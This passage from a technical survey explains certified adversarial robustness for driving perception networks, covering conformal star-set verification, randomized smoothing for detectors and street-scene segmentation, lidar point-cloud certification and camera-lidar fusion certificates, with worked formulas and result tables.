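Hashemi and colleagues tested four networks, each on 200 images. Two of the datasets, CamVid and Cityscapes, contain street scenes.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Image size in pixels | Calibration samples | Coverage | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | U-Net | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | U-Net | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
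| CamVid | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 960 × 720 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 2048 × 1024 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The first three rows use the convex hull, and the last uses the basic method, with far fewer samples and a weaker guarantee. Network size has little direct effect on the time, which depends mostly on how many times the program runs the network and how long each run takes.

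One type of perturbation turns randomly chosen bright pixels black or almost black. Each colour channel of each chosen pixel varies independently, so on CamVid, where the attack affects up to 41,472 pixels (6% of the image), up to 124,416 values vary. The strength of 5/255 presumably describes how much the remaining brightness of these pixels can vary. In other experiments, every pixel can change. For the first three datasets, the paper gives the shares of robust pixels only in charts.

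For one CamVid image, Hashemi and colleagues checked the result by drawing a million further samples. About three in a million gave an output outside the estimated set, far fewer than the 1,000 in a million that the guarantee allows. The intervals were on average almost twice as wide as the range of outputs in these samples, so some pixels may be classed as unknown only because the bounds are loose.

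On Cityscapes, the method left 0.064% of pixels uncertified at an L2 radius of 0.17 and 0.076% at a radius of 0.82. Two methods based on randomized smoothing left between 5% and 39% uncertified at the same radii. The smoothing certificates apply to a smoothed version of the network rather than the original, but they cover every image within the radius, so the lower percentages do not make the new method better.

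The geometry of the L2 ball also helps to explain the low percentages. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million input values, so a random perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.82 changes a typical value by about 0.0003. That is less than a tenth of a grey level if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. With the same L2 norm, an attacker could change one colour channel of one pixel by 210 grey levels, or concentrate the change on the pixels to which the network is most sensitive. Random samples almost never include such images, which may be why the uncertified share barely rises when the radius becomes almost five times as large.

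Even a small uncertified share can matter. The Cityscapes network produces its scores on a grid of 512 by 256 positions, so 0.064% is about 84 positions, more than the 60 or so covered by a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels in the original image.

### Sound and probabilistic modes in NNV3

NNV3 offers both kinds of analysis in one program. The sound mode passes a star set through each layer without losing any possible output. The probabilistic mode estimates a set from samples but stores it as an ordinary star set, so the same code can check either set against a specification. Tumlin and colleagues point out that the two verdicts mean different things. If any step uses sampling, the final result holds only with the coverage and confidence of that step, even if all the other steps are sound.

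The segmentation results that Tumlin and colleagues cite for NNV3 come from lung X-rays, not driving images. Their own test of NNV3's probabilistic mode uses the small YOLO detector from VNN-COMP 2023 and three of its 72 properties, chosen at random, each with a perturbation size of 1/255. NNV3 found that all three held, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. Each check used 9,230 calibration samples and took 111 to 132 seconds.

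Sampling has no advantage on a network of this size. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved most such properties of the small YOLO deterministically within seconds. The times are only roughly comparable because the computers were different, but the faster method also gave the stronger guarantee. The probabilistic mode is useful when a sound analysis would run out of memory, as happened on the larger segmentation networks.

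### Deterministic certificates for street scenes

The star-set proofs for segmentation concern digits and medical images. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) extends the star-set method to U-Nets for three-dimensional scans. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applies formal verification to a segmentation network for landing aircraft. The results of Hashemi and colleagues for an ordinary, unmodified street-scene network are statistical. Slides from the Toulouse research institute ANITI (2026) describe randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic certificates, as the only earlier way to certify pixel classes on large segmentation networks.

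Deterministic certificates exist for street-scene segmentation networks designed to have them. Massena and colleagues limited how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and tested such networks on datasets including Cityscapes. If a perturbation of L2 size ε can move the output by at most ε, the difference between two class scores can change by at most √2·ε. A pixel whose best class leads by 0.5 therefore keeps its class for every perturbation smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. One run of the network gives the margin for every pixel, so the check is fast enough for real-time use and needs no star sets. Massena and colleagues report that it is still difficult for these networks to match the performance of the best smoothed segmentation networks, which need far more computation per image.

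## Certificates from random noise for detectors and street-scene segmentation

Bound propagation and star sets run out of memory on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the majority or median of the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an image, rather than the network itself. This combined output can change only gradually as the image changes, whatever the network's architecture.

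### From votes to a radius

Most later work uses a guarantee proved by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

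Suppose that this class has a probability of at least p, and that p is above 1/2. Then g returns the same class for every image closer to x, in the L2 norm, than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, a standard normal value falls below 1.96 with probability 0.975, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) = 1.96.

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images. The proof looks for the base classifier that suffers most from this move, among all those that choose the right class with probability p around the original image. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the right class still has probability

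Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < R. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond R.

A program cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and f classifies all 100 noisy copies as "pedestrian". If p were below 0.933, the chance of this would be less than 0.933¹⁰⁰, or about 0.001. So p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.50, the certified radius is 0.25 · 1.50 = 0.375.

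More samples increase the radius only slowly. With the same noise, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.62 and 100,000 give 0.95. The radius grows in direct proportion to the noise, but stronger noise also hides the object. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The larger radius needed four times as much noise, which reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%.

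### The certificate belongs to the smoothed system

The guarantee applies to g and not to f, whose output may change well within the certified radius. If a carmaker certifies a smoothed detector on a server and then installs the ordinary detector in the vehicle, the installed detector has no certificate. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and also stresses that smoothing certifies a new, aggregated classifier.

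The proof makes no assumptions about f, which can include region proposals, cropping, NMS or a program that removes noise first. Smoothing can therefore certify two-stage detectors, which are difficult to verify with bound propagation. The certificate is probabilistic because the program may draw an unlucky sample. Unlike the conformal guarantees of Hashemi and colleagues, however, it covers every perturbation within the radius.

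### Medians for box coordinates

A majority vote does not work for box coordinates, because a detector rarely outputs exactly the same number for different noisy copies of an image. Averaging the outputs gives a certificate, but a weak one. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pixels, and its average over the noisy copies is 500. For a radius of 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the certified range of the average is 75 to 925, even if every copy gave exactly 500. The range is this wide because the bound is calculated only from the average and the minimum and maximum possible values, so it includes the effect of extreme outputs that never occurred.

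Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. Whether an edge lies to the left of pixel 103 is a yes-or-no question, so the result for classifiers limits how much the share of "yes" can change. For a perturbation of size up to ε, the median must stay between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the original image:

p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ)

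With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If they lie at pixels 98 and 103, no perturbation within the radius can move the median edge out of that range, however extreme the outermost 15% of outputs are. The program estimates the percentiles from samples, so it leaves a safety margin. With 2,000 samples and 99.999% confidence for each limit, it uses roughly the 100th smallest and 100th largest values instead of the 150th.

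Chiang and colleagues compute the lowest possible IoU by checking the 16 boxes in which each of the four edges is at one end of its range, as the runway study did four years later. They treat the class as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its lower and upper limits are the same.

### A fixed-length list of boxes

Taking medians requires a fixed list of numbers, but a detector outputs a varying number of boxes in no particular order. Suppose the program sorts the boxes from left to right and an image shows two cars. If the detector also reports a dog between them in some noisy copies of the image, the second entry is the dog in those copies and the right-hand car in the others. The range for that entry then covers both objects, so the program can't certify either one.

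Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the boxes into bins by class and position in a 3 by 3 grid, then sorting within each bin. The dog now has its own bin and cannot affect the cars, but a car near a grid line can still change bins from one noisy copy to another. The program fills empty places with infinity, so an object that disappears in too many copies gets an infinite upper limit and no certificate.

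To measure the result, they use average precision (AP), which combines two shares. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. A detection is certifiably correct if its class is fixed and its lowest possible IoU with the labelled box is above 0.5. This gives

certified recall = certifiably correct detections / labelled objects

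certified precision = certifiably correct detections / highest possible number of detections

If an image has 10 labelled cars, 4 certifiably correct detections and at most 16 reported boxes under any perturbation, certified recall is 40% and certified precision is 25%. Chiang and colleagues calculate both at five score thresholds and derive a lower bound on AP under attack.

They tested three detectors on 5,000 images of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with a radius of 0.36, σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noisy copies per image:

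| Detector | AP, ordinary | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduces each detector's AP by at least a third even without an attack, and almost none of the remaining AP is certified. The loss would be much greater without a separate network that removes noise from each noisy copy of the image before detection. With YOLOv3, leaving out this network reduced the smoothed AP from 32.0% to 9.5% and the certified AP from 4.2% to 0.4%.

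The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificates guarantee. An attack within the same radius reduced recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. However, the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger attack could reduce recall further.

These certificates cover the complete detectors, including NMS and, for the two R-CNN models, the region proposals. But Chiang and colleagues consider the certified AP far too low for real applications. In their 2026 review of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues still name median smoothing as the smoothing method for detectors and cite no successor.

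### Votes for two million pixels

Segmentation suits voting better, because each pixel has a class. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents SegCertify, a method that addresses two difficulties of certifying many pixels at once.

A few pixels, mostly where two classes meet, change class under almost any noise. If the certificate had to cover the whole image, a single such pixel could reduce its radius to zero. SegCertify therefore labels a pixel only if one class has a probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. All the labelled pixels then share the radius

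R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this is 0.17.

The other difficulty is that the error probabilities of separate pixels add up, as they would with conformal guarantees. The Bonferroni correction divides the total permitted error by the number of tests. If the total is 0.1%, each of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image is allowed an error probability of about 1 in 2 billion. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, the network would need to assign a pixel the same class in 89 copies without the correction and 98 with it.

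SegCertify usually applies the Holm correction, which is less strict. It sorts the pixels from the clearest result to the least clear and relaxes the limit as pixels pass. Once 90% of the pixels in a Cityscapes image have passed, 97 votes are enough for the next one. With 99.9% confidence, all the labelled pixels keep their classes under every perturbation within the radius.

### Accuracy and image size on Cityscapes

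Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images with HRNetV2, a segmentation network they had trained on noisy images. The program can shrink each noisy image before segmentation and then enlarge the result. The certificate still applies to perturbations of the full-size image, because the shrinking is part of f.

| Image scale | σ | Radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Time per image |
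|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 s |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.34 | 82% | 0.43 | 13% | 71 s |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 s |

The last row uses τ = 0.95 and 500 noisy copies. At that threshold, 100 copies would never be enough, because a class with a probability of exactly 0.95 wins all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time.

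Without noise or smoothing, a normally trained HRNetV2 reaches 97% accuracy and a mean IoU of 0.81 in about half a second. Mean IoU falls much further than accuracy because it weights every class equally, including poles, signs and riders, which cover few pixels.

At σ = 0.50, halving the image size raises accuracy from 34% to 86%. Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the noise. But small objects lose detail. At quarter scale, a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels is only about 5 by 12 pixels.

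### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, add a much stronger noise filter, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, and a single step can also clean a noisy photograph. The cleaned image then goes to a segmentation network that was not trained on noisy images. In their best version, this network is a vision transformer with 571 million parameters.

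They report an average gain of 21 percentage points in accuracy over earlier methods on Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a dataset of general photographs. On Cityscapes, this depends on which SegCertify results serve as the comparison:

| σ | Radius | SegCertify, full scale | SegCertify, quarter scale | Diffusion and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 82% | 65% |
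| 1.00 | 0.67 | 6% | not reported | 47% |

At a radius of 0.34, shrinking the images works better than adding the diffusion model, and it uses a much smaller network. Shrinking also works better at 0.67, since the quarter-scale version had 77% accuracy even at the larger radius of 0.82, although it used five times as many noisy copies. The diffusion model does worse partly because it accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the program has to shrink a street scene considerably and then enlarge it again.

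The diffusion model is more useful for networks trained without noise. At quarter scale and σ = 0.25, it raised the certified accuracy of such an HRNet from 34% to 78%. It also increased the time for a full-size image from 93 to 131 seconds.

Running the diffusion model for many steps instead of one made the results worse, because the model then behaves more like a generator and changes the scene. In one example, a person reading and a flower pot disappeared. A filter that removes people would be dangerous in a vehicle, and a certificate of stability would not reveal the removal.

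### Coarser classes for uncertain pixels

SegCertify abstains when a pixel's votes are split between "car" and "truck", even if all the votes are for some kind of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies such a pixel as "vehicle". The method uses a first set of noisy copies to measure the gap in votes between the two leading classes, and chooses a coarser label if the gap is small. It then tests that label on a separate set of copies, because reusing the first set would invalidate the statistics.

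A program could avoid abstaining by giving every pixel a very general label, so Anani and colleagues reduce the credit for coarse labels. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a correct label that covers G of them earns

(log 19 − log G) / log 19

"Rider" earns 1 point, "human", which covers riders and other people, earns 0.76, and an abstention earns nothing. The score is the average over all pixels, and equals ordinary accuracy for a method without coarse labels. On 200 Cityscapes images, the results were:

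| σ | Radius | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, coarse labels | Score, SegCertify | Score, coarse labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Coarse labels reduce abstentions more than they raise the score, and they help most at the boundaries between objects. With σ = 0.25, abstentions fell from 19.3% to 13.7% of boundary pixels and from 5.1% to 3.7% of other pixels. On ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in adverse conditions, they fell from 35% to 25% of boundary pixels.

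For braking, it may not matter whether an obstacle is a car or a truck. The hierarchy also has an even coarser label, "dynamic obstacle", which is less useful for predicting how the object will move. At a radius of 0.34, the gain of 0.03 is small compared with the effect of image size in the tests by Fischer and colleagues, but a program could use both methods.

### The newest figures for street scenes

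Massena and colleagues reran SegCertify in 2025 on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using an A100 data-centre GPU. They compared it with their own network, which has a built-in limit on how much its output can change. Certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors. The SegCertify results are for 100 images and the best of several noise levels.

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Network runs | Time per image |
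|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Built-in limit | 0.10 | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |
| Built-in limit | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |

Any certificate at radius 0.17 also holds at 0.10, so the smoothed network's true result at 0.10 is at least 84.8%. It therefore leads the other network by about 3 percentage points at 0.10 and by more than 7 at 0.17, but takes about 600 times as long.

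This lead probably comes from the better base network rather than from tighter certificates. Massena and colleagues applied SegCertify to a network with a built-in limit, using small photographs of pets. SegCertify certified more pixels than the limit alone only when it used more than 1,000 noisy copies.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses even more computation. It applies different noise levels to different parts of the image, because a pixel's class depends mostly on nearby pixels, and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness. According to Massena and colleagues, it took 153,600 samples and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

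### Network runs per camera frame

SegCertify's standard setting runs the network 110 times per image, 10 times to guess the classes and 100 to test them. For one camera recording 25 frames per second, that would mean 2,750 runs per second. The median-smoothed detectors would need 50,000 runs per second. Lébé and colleagues consider median smoothing difficult to use wherever detection has to be fast.

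Some of the measured time is avoidable. In the tests by Massena and colleagues, doubling the number of runs from 60 to 120 added only about 3 seconds to a total of about 60, so each run takes roughly 0.05 seconds. Most of the remaining time probably goes into calculating statistics for every pixel. These calculations took about 30 of the 93 seconds in the tests by Fischer and colleagues, who did not optimise their program. With 100 copies, a pixel can receive from 0 to 100 votes, so a program could compute the 101 possible results once and look them up.

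The network runs are harder to avoid. At 0.05 seconds each, 120 runs take 6 seconds, which is 150 times the interval between frames. The runs are independent, so they can be split across GPUs, but keeping up with one camera would take about 150 such GPUs. The number of runs can be reduced only so far, because for a full Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, the correction for multiple tests requires at least 75 noisy copies even if every vote is unanimous.

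*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a certificate usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, and cites a method that uses fewer if the user accepts a somewhat smaller radius. This can be worthwhile, because in the pedestrian example, cutting the number of unanimous votes from 100,000 to 100 shrank the radius by only about 60%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's class probabilities. This reduces the computation per image almost tenfold, and on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4, the method was up to 494 times faster. It also needs no training on noisy images. If a detector could achieve the same maximum speed-up, its 2,000 runs would take about as long as four ordinary ones. So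 far, the results are for image classifiers. The calculation relies on the network having few outputs, but a segmentation network has millions and a detector also outputs coordinates.

### Certificates computed offline

A developer could avoid the time limit by certifying recorded images on a server before releasing the software, but those certificates would not cover the frames a vehicle later records. Two frames that differ by one grey level in each of the 6.3 million values of a Cityscapes image are 9.8 apart in L2 distance, more than 50 times the radius of 0.17. Even two pictures of the same empty street are therefore probably too far apart for one certificate to cover both.

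Offline certificates can still serve as a test. If the recorded images are a random sample from the roads where the vehicle will drive, the share of certified pixels estimates the share in new frames from those roads, though it guarantees nothing about any single frame. A developer could use it to compare two versions of the software or to find scenes with many uncertain pixels.

The vehicle would also have to run the smoothed network, since the certificates do not apply to the ordinary one. Fischer and colleagues note that SegCertify can predict faster with fewer noisy copies if the user accepts a higher chance of error. But even ten copies per frame would mean 250 network runs per second for each camera, and the noise would reduce accuracy just as it does during certification.

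A certificate computed in the vehicle can protect against an attack on the current frame, which an offline certificate for another image cannot do. If an attacker has changed a frame by an L2 distance of 0.1 and the vehicle certifies the changed frame at a radius of 0.17, the original frame lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the class of any certified pixel.

### Blur, shifts and other transformations

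Another objection is that Gaussian noise and L2 distances bear little relation to the disturbances that affect cameras on the road. One answer is to randomise the strength of a disturbance instead of the pixel values. For example, to certify a classifier against horizontal shifts, a program can shift the image by random distances and take the class predicted most often. If the standard deviation of the shifts is 5 pixels and the winning class has a probability of at least 0.933, the same formula guarantees the result for every shift of less than 5 · 1.50 = 7.5 pixels.

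This works directly for transformations that combine in a simple way, such as two shifts that add up to a third. Zoom blur and pixelation don't combine this way, so Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate such a transformation and add further noise inside it, which makes a similar proof possible. The result depends on how well the second network imitates the real effect, although they prove a limit on the imitation error and consider it negligible in practice. Their certificates are for image classifiers.

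SegCertify can use the same idea, because its votes, threshold and corrections do not depend on the type of noise. Fischer and colleagues demonstrated this by rotating three-dimensional models of single objects, and their network labelled the objects' parts with 69% accuracy. Their certificates for street scenes cover only additive pixel noise.

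## Lidar and camera-lidar fusion

Many automated vehicles carry a lidar as well as cameras. A lidar scan is a list of points in space, typically around 100,000, and some detectors combine it with the camera image.

### Points instead of pixels

A camera image always has the same number of values in the same positions, so a verifier can give each value an interval. A point cloud has no such fixed form. An attacker or a change in the scene can add or delete points as well as move them, but an L-infinity or L2 ball covers only the movements.

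The order of the points in a lidar scan carries no meaning, so a network should give the same output for any order. PointNet, a widely used design, achieves this by running every point through the same layers and then taking the maximum of each feature across all points, which does not depend on their order. But this max pooling step is already hard to bound in image networks, and here it can have thousands of inputs.

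Many driving detectors instead divide space into small boxes called voxels and compute features for each one. If the voxels are 10 cm wide and a point lies 9.99 cm from the left wall of its voxel, moving it 0.2 mm to the right puts it in the next voxel. This may empty the first voxel and fill an empty one. The features jump when a point crosses a wall, however small the movement. If 20 points lie this close to a wall, they can be assigned to voxels in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million.

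### Proofs for single objects

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents 3DCertify, the first verifier for point-cloud networks. The paper applies it to PointNet, which does not use voxels. The network sorts computer-designed models of aircraft, tables and other objects into 40 categories. Most experiments use 100 objects with only 64 points each.

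When an object turns by an angle θ around the vertical axis, a point's x-coordinate changes from x to x·cos θ − y·sin θ. 3DCertify replaces this curve with a straight line, x − yθ, and adds an interval to cover the error. For a point at distance 1 from the axis, the error is at most θ²/2. This bound is 0.00015 for a turn of up to 1° but 0.55 for a turn of up to 60°, so the program splits a range of ±60° into 60 pieces and verifies each one separately. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of rotation axes.

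| Rotation | Correctly classified objects certified |
|---|---|
| Vertical axis, ±60° | 95.7% |
| Two axes, ±10° | 73.9% |
| Three axes, ±5° | 58.7% |

More points make the max pooling step harder to bound. For a rotation of ±3° without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. With 64 points, a proof took one to two minutes. Lorenz and colleagues also bounded the rotated positions of 300,000 points in about 0.1 seconds, but these bounds are only the input to a proof about a network.

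When every point could move independently by up to 0.01, about 1% of the object's size, 3DCertify certified no objects for networks with ordinary training. For a network trained with interval bounds, it certified 91% of objects at 64 points per object and 95% at 2,048.

3DCertify leaves out PointNet's alignment networks, which compute a matrix from the point cloud and multiply the points or their features by it. Both factors are then uncertain. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, bound such a product ab with linear functions. Since a − a_min and b − b_min cannot be negative, neither can their product, which gives

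ab ≥ b_min·a + a_min·b − a_min·b_min

An upper bound follows in the same way. For a nine-layer network with alignment and 1,024 points per object, the average certified L-infinity radius was 0.37, but the lowest was 0.001, so the average is a poor indicator of the weakest cases. The search for a radius could take up to ten steps of about two minutes each on a server processor.

### Added and deleted points

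*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) handles added and deleted points by voting. It assigns each point to one of many groups by its coordinates, classifies each group separately and returns the most common class. An added or deleted point affects one group, while a moved point can affect both the group it leaves and the one it joins.

Suppose 300 groups vote for "car" and 59 for "van", the runner-up. Each affected group can reduce the lead of 241 votes by two, so an attacker must add more than 120 points or move more than 60 to change the result. This guarantee is deterministic because the program uses no random samples. On the same 40 categories, PointCert guaranteed the right class for 79% of objects when an attacker could change up to 50 points in any way, while two earlier probabilistic methods guaranteed none. *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Point Cloud Models* (TPC,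 2022) gives probabilistic certificates against rotation, shearing and tapering.

3DCertify, 3DVerifier and PointCert certify networks that receive a single object without the surrounding street. 3DCertify can also certify labels for an object's parts, such as the wings of an aircraft, but the network does not have to find the object first. Voting among groups of points would be difficult to transfer to a whole driving scene. If a distant pedestrian accounts for 30 points in a scan and the program divides the scan into 400 groups, at least 370 groups contain none of those points.

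*Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests complete lidar detectors without proving properties of them. It exposes six detectors to increasingly strong perturbations, because a single successful attack does not show whether the detector was weak or the attack unusually strong.

### One movement, two sensors

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify complete detectors that combine a camera and a lidar. In their scenarios, the car ahead turns by up to 30° in either direction or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. An adversary may choose the worst angle or distance, which changes both the image and the point cloud. There is no simple formula for the new image, so they generate both inputs with the driving simulator CARLA.

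COMMIT does not randomise the angle itself, as some smoothing methods for image shifts do. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixel values and point coordinates, and covers the angles with a grid:

1. Divide the 60° range into 600 intervals of 0.1° and generate an image and a point cloud at each grid angle.
2. Find the largest L2 distance between neighbouring images, M_x, and between neighbouring point clouds, M_p.
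3. Divide each distance by the standard deviation of its noise and combine them: ε = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).
4. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each grid angle. Anywhere in the adjoining interval, the median of each output lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε) and Φ(ε) of these results.
5. Take the worst result over all intervals.

For example, if both standard deviations are 0.25, M_x is 0.15 and M_p is 0.2, then the two terms are 0.6 and 0.8. This makes ε equal to 1, so the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles. As with median smoothing for camera detectors, the certificate applies to the smoothed system and holds with a stated confidence, here 95%.

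The grid has to be fine. With 1,000 copies and the permitted error spread over 600 intervals, a certificate is impossible once ε exceeds about 2.35. For a certificate to be possible, neighbouring images can therefore differ by at most 0.59 in L2 distance, even if their point clouds are identical. COMMIT's images are only 64 by 87 pixels. In a larger image, the same movement of a car's outline would change more pixels by larger amounts, so the method would need a finer grid or more noise.

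The proof also depends on an unproved assumption that, within a small interval, no two inputs differ by more than the inputs at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this on images with randomly chosen pairs of angles. Lidar data could violate it if a beam hits a car's thin aerial in the middle of an interval but misses it at both ends and reaches a wall 18 metres behind. The readings at the two ends would be almost identical, but one point would move 18 metres in between. The definition of M_p also compares the coordinates of two scans that have the same number of points in matching order, so it does not cover points that appear or vanish as the car turns.

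### A lower bound on three-dimensional IoU

The IoU of two three-dimensional boxes is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. Seven numbers describe a box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its angle on the road. Smoothing gives an interval for each number, and COMMIT uses these intervals to derive a lower bound on the IoU.

The bound treats height and ground area separately. For the height, the program finds the smallest possible vertical overlap. For the ground area, it draws an envelope around every rectangle that the intervals for position and angle allow. Any part of the predicted rectangle that misses the true one must lie in the part of the envelope outside the true rectangle, so

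shared ground area ≥ width · length − area of the envelope outside the true rectangle

The smallest possible box gives a lower bound on the shared volume, and the largest gives an upper bound on the combined volume.

Suppose the true car is 4 m long and 2 m wide. The predicted size, height above the road and angle are exact, but the centre may be off by up to 0.2 m in either direction, both lengthwise and sideways. The envelope containing every possible predicted rectangle measures 4.4 by 2.4 m, or 10.56 m², of which 2.56 m² lie outside the true rectangle. The shared area is therefore at least 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 m², and the IoU at least 5.44/(16 − 5.44) = 0.52. The true minimum is higher, at 0.75, because the bound counts the margin on all four sides, while a shifted rectangle can extend past the true one on at most two.

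If the angle may also be off by 5°, the bound falls to 0.28. A low certified IoU can therefore come from the bound as well as from the detector.

### Results for four detectors

Huang and colleagues compared two fusion detectors with one camera detector and one lidar detector. They trained the detectors on 3,500 simulated frames from one CARLA town and certified 62 scenarios for each type of movement. The scenarios varied in location, the car's colour, and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the smoothed detector's confidence is always at least 0.8, and the share in which its box always has an IoU of at least 0.5.

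| Detector | Sensors | ±20°, confidence | ±20°, IoU | ±30°, confidence | ±30°, IoU | 10–15 m, confidence | 10–15 m, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 69% | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two conditions are certified separately, so the results of 50% and 53% for CLOCs at ±30° guarantee only that about 3% of scenarios meet both.

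Where the certified share is zero, the detector sometimes did fail. In every scenario, Huang and colleagues found rotations within ±15° that brought the IoU of FocalsConv's box below 0.5, with or without smoothing. Within ±10°, the smoothed version passed the same test in every scenario, but its certified share was still zero, so the bound was probably too loose in that case. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, no detector was certified for any scenario, although smoothed CLOCs met that threshold in 68% of scenarios under the worst rotation found within ±30°.

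Smoothing made CLOCs more robust to large rotations. Under the worst rotation found within ±30°, confidence was at least 0.8 in 50% of scenarios with smoothing and 3% without it.

The figures for SECOND's boxes contradict each other. In the main results, all 62 scenarios have a certified IoU of at least 0.5 at ±10° and ±20°, but a separate comparison of sampling methods on 15 of these scenarios gives 0% for the same angles.

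Huang and colleagues run each detector on 600,000 noisy inputs to certify one rotation scenario and 500,000 to certify one distance scenario, but they report no run times. If each run took 0.05 seconds, a rotation scenario would take more than eight hours per detector. They point out that this work happens before deployment, but each certificate covers only one simulated scene with one car ahead.

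The simulated scenes are also much easier than real ones. All four detectors reached an average precision of 100% on the simulated test data. On real cars of moderate difficulty in the KITTI dataset, MonoCon reached 19%, SECOND 78%, CLOCs 81% and FocalsConv 85%.

### A limited number of changed pixels

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels in each input by any amount. In its driving example, a network separates road from non-road in KITTI scenes using a colour image and a lidar depth image. Both images are 375 by 1,242 pixels, so the network does not have to process an unordered point cloud.

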